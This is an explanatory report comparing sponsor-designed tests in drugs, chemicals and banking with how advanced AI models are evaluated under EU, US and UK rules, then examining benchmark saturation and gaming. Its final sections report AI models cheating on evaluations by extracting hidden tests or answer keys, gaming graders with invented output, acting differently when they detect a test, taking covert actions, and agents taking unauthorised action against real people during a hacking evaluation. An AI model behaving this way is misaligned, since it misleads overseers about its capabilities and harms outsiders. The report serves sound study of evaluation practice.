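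In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed 33 company-sponsored trials that directly compared newer antipsychotic drugs. The sponsor's drug did better in 90 percent of them. Some trials of the same two drugs had opposite conclusions, depending on who had paid. Which drug is better can't depend on the sponsor, so the design or the reporting must have favoured the company that paid.

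### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

Suppose a new sleeping pill gives patients 40 extra minutes of sleep. An older pill gives 50 minutes at its usual dose and 30 at half that dose, and a placebo gives 20. The company can truthfully report that its pill beat the placebo by 20 minutes, or half the usual dose of the older pill by 10. Its pill would have lost by 10 minutes if the company had compared it with the older pill at the usual dose. All three results could come from trials with real patients, accurate measurements and analyses planned in advance.

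A rival drug can also look bad at too high a dose. In 2000, John Geddes and colleagues reviewed 52 trials of newer antipsychotic drugs, many of which compared them with haloperidol, an older drug. The newer drugs looked better overall in trials that used high doses of haloperidol. When the dose was 12 milligrams a day or less, the newer drugs were no more effective or tolerable overall, though they still caused fewer movement disorders.

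The choice of outcome can do more harm. In the 1980s doctors gave the heart drugs encainide and flecainide to some patients who had an irregular heartbeat after a heart attack, because it seemed reasonable to expect that a more regular heartbeat would mean fewer deaths. The drugs made the heartbeat more regular, but more patients died. By 1991 a trial funded by the American government had found that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A company that had measured only heartbeats would honestly have reported a success.

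In FDA trials, a company has to justify such choices when it agrees on a protocol. But a trial against a placebo can reasonably satisfy a regulator that wants to know whether a drug works, and a doctor may still learn little from it because she wants to know whether the drug works better than the one she already prescribes.

### One chemical, two kinds of study

A dispute over bisphenol A (BPA) led to an experiment that compared an official protocol with researchers' own methods. Manufacturers use BPA in hard plastics and in the linings of food cans. According to Barry Delclos, an FDA scientist, people are widely exposed to small amounts, less than 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Studies that followed official guidelines found no effects at low doses, but many academic studies did. Either side could attribute the disagreement to the other's methods or rats.

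Three American bodies, including the FDA, therefore set up CLARITY-BPA. According to the US National Toxicology Program (NTP), one FDA facility dosed the rats for both parts of the project. In the official part, FDA scientists ran a guideline study with 50 rats of each sex for each dose and age. They gave doses from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms, starting before birth, and examined the animals after one year and after two years. University researchers used their own methods to study samples from animals with identical exposure. They did not know which samples came from dosed animals until they had finished.

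The FDA scientists concluded that BPA had minimal effects. But in *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies*, the academics reported harm to the brain, heart, ovaries, prostate and other organs. Many effects appeared at the lowest dose, and many did not increase steadily with dose. Toxicologists usually expect a higher dose to do more harm, so an effect that appears at 2.5 micrograms and disappears at 250 may look like chance. The academics replied that they had seen low-dose effects in several organs of the same animals, and that hormones can behave this way. The participants hoped to combine everything in one final report but could not agree, according to NIEHS (2021), the government institute that paid for much of the work.

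Both methods could have gone wrong. A laboratory that measures 20 outcomes at five doses makes 100 comparisons, and about five will look significant by chance if BPA does nothing. Blinding doesn't prevent that. A study with 50 rats in each group, on the other hand, would more often than not miss an increase in the rate of a tumour from 4 to 12 percent. Regulators still disagree. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority lowered the amount it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, largely because of effects on the immune system in mice, while the FDA has kept its view that approved uses are safe.

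No applicant designed any of the CLARITY-BPA studies, so they are a poor guide to applicants' protocols. The academics had no BPA to sell and, if anything, their careers gained from finding an effect. The official test produced the result that manufacturers preferred. The experiment still shows that letting researchers choose their own methods can change the answer even when nobody is trying to sell the product.

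### Which failures came from freedom, and which from weak review

Better review would have stopped most of the cladding frauds while still letting companies choose which wall to test. A technician who compared the wall with the drawings would have found the magnesium oxide. An inspector who read Kingspan's 2005 report would have seen that it covered one wall, and a rule requiring a new test for a new formula would have ended the claims in 2006. One of the options Celotex discussed in November 2013 was legitimate. It could have tested a representative wall and made clear that the result covered only that wall. Letting companies choose the wall became dangerous when the company and its certifiers treated the result as a property of the foam.

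Supervisors could have read every document about a bank's model and still missed the problem, because a model that is slightly too optimistic looks much like an accurate one. The only reliable check was to wait and compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. If a bank predicts that 100 of its 10,000 loans will default and 150 do, a recession could explain the difference in one year. Several such years in a row, at a bank whose competitors forecast better, would justify higher capital requirements. Regulators had the same difficulty with official CO2 values until fuel meters gave them actual consumption to compare.

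Drug trials are the clearest case against letting applicants design their own tests, because sponsors' products did better even though the usual quality checks found little wrong with the trials. A reviewer could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to compare their drug with the best existing treatment, at its normal dose, and to measure an outcome that patients care about. But each requirement takes a decision away from the company, so at some point strict review becomes an official test.

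This evidence doesn't give a false-pass rate to compare with the one for official tests. A favourable trial result does not necessarily mean that a bad drug got through, and nobody knows how many other walls passed with help. The direction of the errors is clearer. Errors in the official vacuum cleaner test hurt some manufacturers and helped others, whereas errors in bank models mostly lowered the banks' own capital requirements, and trials of antipsychotic drugs mostly favoured their sponsors.

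## Who writes the tests for advanced AI models

A drug company designs its own trials, but it can't sell the drug unless the FDA approves it. In the European Union, the United States and Britain, no authority has to approve an advanced AI model before release. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. European law now requires developers to test these models, and governments have begun to write a few tests of their own, but nobody has written a fixed official test like the WLTP for cars.

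### How a developer tests for a dangerous capability

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes the process in detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission released it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported the Code, while Meta refused to sign.

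The developer starts with a threat scenario, a description of how its model could lead to serious harm. Suppose it worries that criminals could use the model to break into company networks. It might imagine beginners who need the model to carry out the whole attack, or professionals who only want to work faster. A model that is useless to the beginners could still be valuable to the professionals, so the choice of scenario affects the rest of the evaluation.

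The developer then turns the scenario into tasks it can score. It might build a simulated company network and count how often the model gets in. It could also use a set of exam-style questions, or an "uplift study", which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. Its score is 30 percent if the developer reports the average, but about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵) if a task counts as solved when at least one of five independent attempts succeeds. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without getting caught.

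Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show all it can do. A model may fail a test because it has no tool for running code, because the testers stopped it too early, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Testers can improve the harness (the software that gives the model its tasks and tools), allow more computing time, or retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed the measured capability of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

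The developer compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. Suppose it decides to add stronger safeguards if the model can solve half of the tasks, and allows a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so it acts at 40 percent. If a model solves 35 percent of the tasks with a simple harness and 55 percent with a better one, the developer will add the safeguards only if the testers built the better harness.

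CSET points out that a threshold set in advance stops a developer from raising the level of risk it tolerates just before a release. Registering a drug trial has a similar effect, but a developer can revise its thresholds more easily than a company can change a trial that has begun. Under the Code, a developer that changes its thresholds must record how and why, and send the new version within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

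Finally, the developer writes a report and gives the AI Office a full version before the model goes on the European market. The Code requires a public summary only if the model could be riskier than those already on sale, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

| Step | What the Code requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Coverage of four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control; a search for others | How many scenarios to write, how detailed they are, and who the attackers are |
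| Tasks | State-of-the-art methods, including some open-ended testing | Which tasks to use, how hard they are and how to score them |
| Elicitation | At least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario, and tools like those that customers will have | How much time and computing power to spend, and when to stop |
| Threshold | Measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached; a safety margin | Where the levels lie, how big the margin is, and how much risk is acceptable |
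| Report | All relevant results and at least five random samples from each test, for the AI Office | How to justify the release, and most of what the public sees |

The requirement in the elicitation row is less strict than it looks, because the developer wrote the scenario that testers work from. Testers have to match the attackers in that scenario, so they can stop much earlier if it describes a beginner with a laptop than if it describes a well-funded gang.

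### What European law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools". According to CSET, this currently covers models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code does not set one procedure for every firm, as the WLTP does, although the Act's wording suggests something similar. It requires developers to show that their results are accurate, informative about behaviour outside the test, and reproducible by other researchers. Two developers can meet these requirements with different tasks, harnesses and scoring rules, and nobody could then compare their results.

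Under the Act, developers can rely on the Code until the EU has a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec started with a different part of the law, which covers high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. For now, developers and evaluators are more likely to use the same software than the same test. AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, for free in 2024 and later added dozens of ready-made tests. These can help anyone who wants to check a developer's work, but European law does not require developers to use them.

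The Code has firmer rules about who else must test the model. Besides doing its own evaluations, a developer must bring in qualified outsiders who are financially independent of it and free from its control. It must give them enough computing power, information and time, with at least 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations. Where necessary, the evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' questions without permission, so the evaluators can reuse a secret test.

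The rule on independence applies to each developer separately, although only a handful of companies build such models. An evaluator might be independent of each company but still depend on the industry for business, as BRE did when it tested cladding for manufacturers.

A developer can also avoid outside evaluation before release in two ways. The first is to show that the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that met the Code's conditions. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the old one on simple benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that the developer chooses. The second applies if the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it may still release the model.

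After release, the developer must normally let other independent evaluators use the model free of charge. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would make the model much more dangerous. Drug companies have no comparable duty to supply independent researchers with their drugs.

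Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties in the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Signing the Code does not give complete protection, because the text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

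The Commission can therefore test a model with its own methods if it doubts the developer's, which would be a check on tests that developers design to suit themselves. But developers do not need its approval before releasing a model, so the Commission is more like an inspector who tests cars already on the road than an authority that approves them for sale.

### The American framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary government test of how well AI models can hack into computer systems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics, or when companies would start to use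 the framework.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu explains that under the order, national security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of hacking skills. A model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

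Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for an evaluation, so it leaves little time to adapt a test to an unfamiliar model.

A secret benchmark prevents developers from training their models on the questions. In Lazear's model, however, secrecy works only if the penalty for failing is large enough, and AI developers who dislike the conditions can decline to take part. A high score also brings extra scrutiny, so a developer gains if its model looks less capable than it is. Government testers would need to be good at eliciting a model's full capabilities to overcome this.

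Outsiders also can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. Liu objects that nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake. She wants research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the Defense Department under contract, to check the assessments. She argues that these contracts keep the centres from depending on AI companies for money. But the NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking.

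### The centre that stopped publishing

The United States also has a civilian testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models before and after release. Later that year, it and AISI jointly tested a model from each company before release.

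The Trump administration has since reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, June 2026). One CAISI result still came out in July 2026, when Britain's AISI published the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking.

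In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Citing two unnamed former officials, it said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more money to the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

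An official test is much less useful to everyone except the government if its results aren't published, because buyers can't compare models and researchers can't look for errors in the method. There are good reasons to withhold attack instructions or secret test questions, but a score usually reveals neither.

### DualChem

Some details of one government-backed test are public. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them, built the chemistry benchmark DualChem with CAISSI under a research agreement from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem contains 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Unlike earlier benchmarks, which mostly used openly harmful requests, DualChem uses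 realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67 percent. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

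With 600 questions, a score of 67 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points. The benchmark can distinguish an average model from the best ones, but not two models that are 2 points apart. If 100 of the questions concern one branch of chemistry, the margin for that branch is about 9 points. Accuracy is also a proxy for the harm that worries governments, since a beginner with a correct answer may still lack the equipment or skill to use it.

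DualChem falls between the two categories of test. The government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale wrote most of the test, but neither developed the models being tested. It is a held-out test, meaning that developers don't see the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, doing well on familiar questions without having the underlying skill. The problem is real, but Scale sells the solution he recommends and hopes to build similar benchmarks on other subjects. Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025. An official test needs protection from such interests even if nobody acts on them.

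### California asks developers for their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, mostly leaves the tests to developers. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside evaluators. It must also report serious incidents to the state.

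*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, defends this approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. The companies' evidence also helps lawmakers decide what to require later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. After finishing their work on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

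Trust is easier to arrange than verification. The state can penalise a developer that breaks the promises in its framework, but it has little to enforce if the developer promises little. Suppose one company commits to retraining every new model to stop it refusing requests and then running 200 hacking tasks, while another promises "appropriate testing". The first breaks its promise if it runs only 150 tasks, but the second may keep its promise without running any. Singer and colleagues write that how detailed frameworks should be is one of the questions California still has to settle, and they think the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

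### Britain's institute has tests but no powers

AISI, which the British government set up in November 2023, probably comes closest to writing official tests for AI. It builds its own tests, including simulated networks on which it measured how far seven models could get through a multi-step cyberattack. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

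This weakness became obvious in the autumn. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By contrast, a carmaker that refused to supply a car for the WLTP would not get approval.

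AISI has not asked for such powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent and offers to develop them with industry. AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", though it hopes that best practice can later inform formal technical standards. Official car tests also grew out of years of technical meetings with manufacturers, but governments then wrote them into law. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* that the government's plans contained "no obligation on AI developers".

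A government that runs its own AI tests also takes on some of the developers' risks, including the risk, largely absent from car crash tests, that the system being tested will cause harm outside the laboratory. In 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests and says that more work remains.

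### The case for a common government suite

AISI ran the same hacking tasks on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Nobody could have worked this out from the developers' own tests, which may differ in difficulty.

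The other main argument is independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that letting laboratories police their own models weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm. The AP contrasted AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests and publishes the results. Developers do hire outside evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access or do without them. AISI wrote in a 2024 post that state bodies can also use national security expertise in their tests. A private evaluator may not know which step in making a weapon stops most people who try, and a government may have good reason not to share that information.

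Some supporters want common methods without a new regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that AISI promote the international standardisation of safety tools and methods, but opposes making AISI a regulator. An international network of government evaluators has been working on shared practice and met in Seoul in July 2026. A method that several governments recognise could save developers from repeating the same evaluation in each country, as the OECD's chemical testing guidelines do for manufacturers.

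CAISI's recent history weakens the argument that government tests are independent. They are independent only if the testers can resist lobbying by developers, and the public benefits from them only if politicians allow the results to be published. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asks what role government testing has if officials encourage companies to build their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders, and nobody in the American government has given a clear answer.

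### The case for tests designed for each model

Developers argue that the science is too young to settle on one test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a 2024 paper from an association of leading developers, described the measurement of AI safety as "relatively immature", with little scientific consensus. The association's members benefit from this view because an official test would bind them, but people outside the industry also see gaps. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

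Not every open question is scientific. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the research, sorts problems into three groups: those on which there is no scientific or technical consensus, those in which AI conflicts with established ways of managing risk, and those in which developers fail to do what everyone agrees on. Immature science is a good reason not to prescribe a test for the first group, but a poor reason for the third. A regulator could, for example, require every developer to state how many attempts it allowed the model per task, even before there is agreement on the best tasks.

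A stronger objection is that official tests may take too long to write. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. If it doubles every six months, then by the time a test suite that takes two years to agree on is ready, models will be able to complete tasks 16 times as long as when the work began. Tasks that were hard at the start could be trivial by then. The US Department of Energy took years to fit variable-speed air conditioners into its official test, even though their capabilities weren't growing in the meantime.

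The Code's drafters, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, tried to allow for this. The Code requires some open-ended testing for abilities that nobody expected, since an official suite could hardly include tests for them. The drafters also want regulators to recognise alternative methods that give equal or better safety.

Models also reach their users in different ways. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and block suspicious customers. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company can't take it back. Both models might get the same score on the same test, although the second is easier to misuse. The Code therefore requires developers to take their release plans into account and to test safeguards against deliberate attacks, including retraining where relevant.

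This is a good argument against a single score, but a regulator could write separate official tests for models that people download and models they use through a company's service. The WLTP already treats different kinds of car differently, and every manufacturer still follows the same text.

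## What happens to fixed test suites for AI

No regulator has prescribed a fixed test suite for advanced AI models, but developers have used shared ones for years. When they release a model, they publish its scores on well-known benchmarks, and customers, journalists and safety teams compare the figures. The history of these benchmarks is probably the best evidence of how an official suite would age.

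### A test that lasted fourteen months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed FrontierMath to stay difficult. A typical problem in its hardest part, Tier 4, would take a specialist several hours. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all but one problem, scoring 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

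A saturated test can't distinguish a good model from a better one. The official CO2 test for cars never had this problem, because it can still measure an improvement from 100 g/km to 90. The WLTP also took eight years to get from its first road map to EU law, while models saturated Tier 4 in 14 months.

A test can saturate without anyone gaming it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems, so Epoch AI withholds some and compares scores on the two sets. In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the 20 withheld problems. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of the withheld ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Most of the progress up to that model was therefore probably real, though the comparison doesn't cover Astra.

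Some of the later rise may come from repairs to the test, since an error in the answer key can make a correct answer count as wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 48 problems to 43.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the fault, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each candidate.

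Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in many of them. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found that 82 tasks (59.4 percent) were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. In one, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

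If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, the highest score a model could honestly get would be about 84 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case its reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the software, which the model must have seen in training. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

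OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original solution or the wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

The replacement did not last either. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and a team of engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

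A score of 80.3 percent means that the model passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. This need not involve cheating. Some broken tasks have tests that reject correct work, which lowers scores, but others have tests that check so little that a half-finished solution passes. The engineers found such lenient tests in 9.4 percent of the benchmark.

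Such faults matter more once a score has consequences. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that solves half the tasks in a hacking test, and 30 percent of the tasks are impossible. A model that solves 60 percent of the possible tasks scores only 42 percent overall, so the regulator would not require the safeguards.

### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can also influence its score by choosing which version of a model takes the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the 2025 results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), a study of a public ranking based on users' votes, reported that some developers could test several variants in private and publish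 only the best score. That score will usually be too high, and readers can correct for this only if they know how many variants the developer tested.

Scores can also change after publication. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back to 4.2 percent. The FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a developer reruns tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thinks there is a more innocent explanation, because the model, settings and grading often change in the last hours before a launch.

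Outsiders can rarely settle such arguments. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time.

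An official test would help most with this problem. It could specify which version of the model to test, how many attempts to allow and which settings to publish, just as the WLTP specifies the road load and the gear changes.

### One model, two scores

When a regulator prescribes the settings, its choice of settings can matter more than the questions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

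ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer that preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
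|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games.

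ARC Prize replies that the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. It now publishes both figures. Many reports of Astra's launch nevertheless compared its 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also gained from a better harness, going from 30.2 percent to clearing every level with one built by Nvidia.

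A regulator should use the standard figure to rank models, but the highest figure a determined user could reach to judge whether a model is dangerous. Any paying customer, including a criminal, can use the features in the adapter, so 62.7 percent would be an underestimate for a danger test.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task its intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that revealed the expected answer.

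| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The estimates differ so much partly because the longest tasks carry a lot of weight. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of these tasks. It considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

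A customer who wants honest work should look at the lowest estimate. Getting at files that the testers have hidden is close to the skill a security agency worries about, so the agency can't simply count the cheating as failure. It would learn more from the 11.3 hours together with a separate account of how, and how often, the model cheated.

The problem may grow as training methods change. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, put models in eight situations where they could score well by doing something the user didn't want. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grader checks only the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary in the right format. Every model exploited such loopholes in most of the situations. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly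 available models before and after training that rewards them for reaching correct answers by reasoning, and found that the rate of exploitation rose by between 32 and 170 percent. Telling models not to exploit the loophole reduced the rate, but not to zero.

### When the model notices the test

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and used the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model had inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was facing a benchmark, then guessed which one. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one instance of a wider pattern, which doesn't depend on whether a model is conscious. Test conditions can affect a model's behaviour the way steering-wheel movement affected Volkswagen's software.

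Models often show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic examined models' internal representations and found such signs in about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16 percent of a destructive coding test, but in under 1 percent of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. Models also sometimes say they may be in a test, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one Anthropic evaluation.

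A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Better evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the models then took fewer of them. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about whether they were in a test, and rarer when the researchers added such reasoning. Part of the improvement therefore depended on the models' apparent belief that they were being tested.

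Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in real use

In their example, which uses invented numbers, a model schemes against its users in 5 percent of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is at most 10 percent. Suppose testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points. The differential is −20, so the rate in real use is 5 − (−20), or 25 percent. That is 15 points above the claimed maximum, even though the test result was well below it. Any suppression of more than 5 points would make the developer's claim false.

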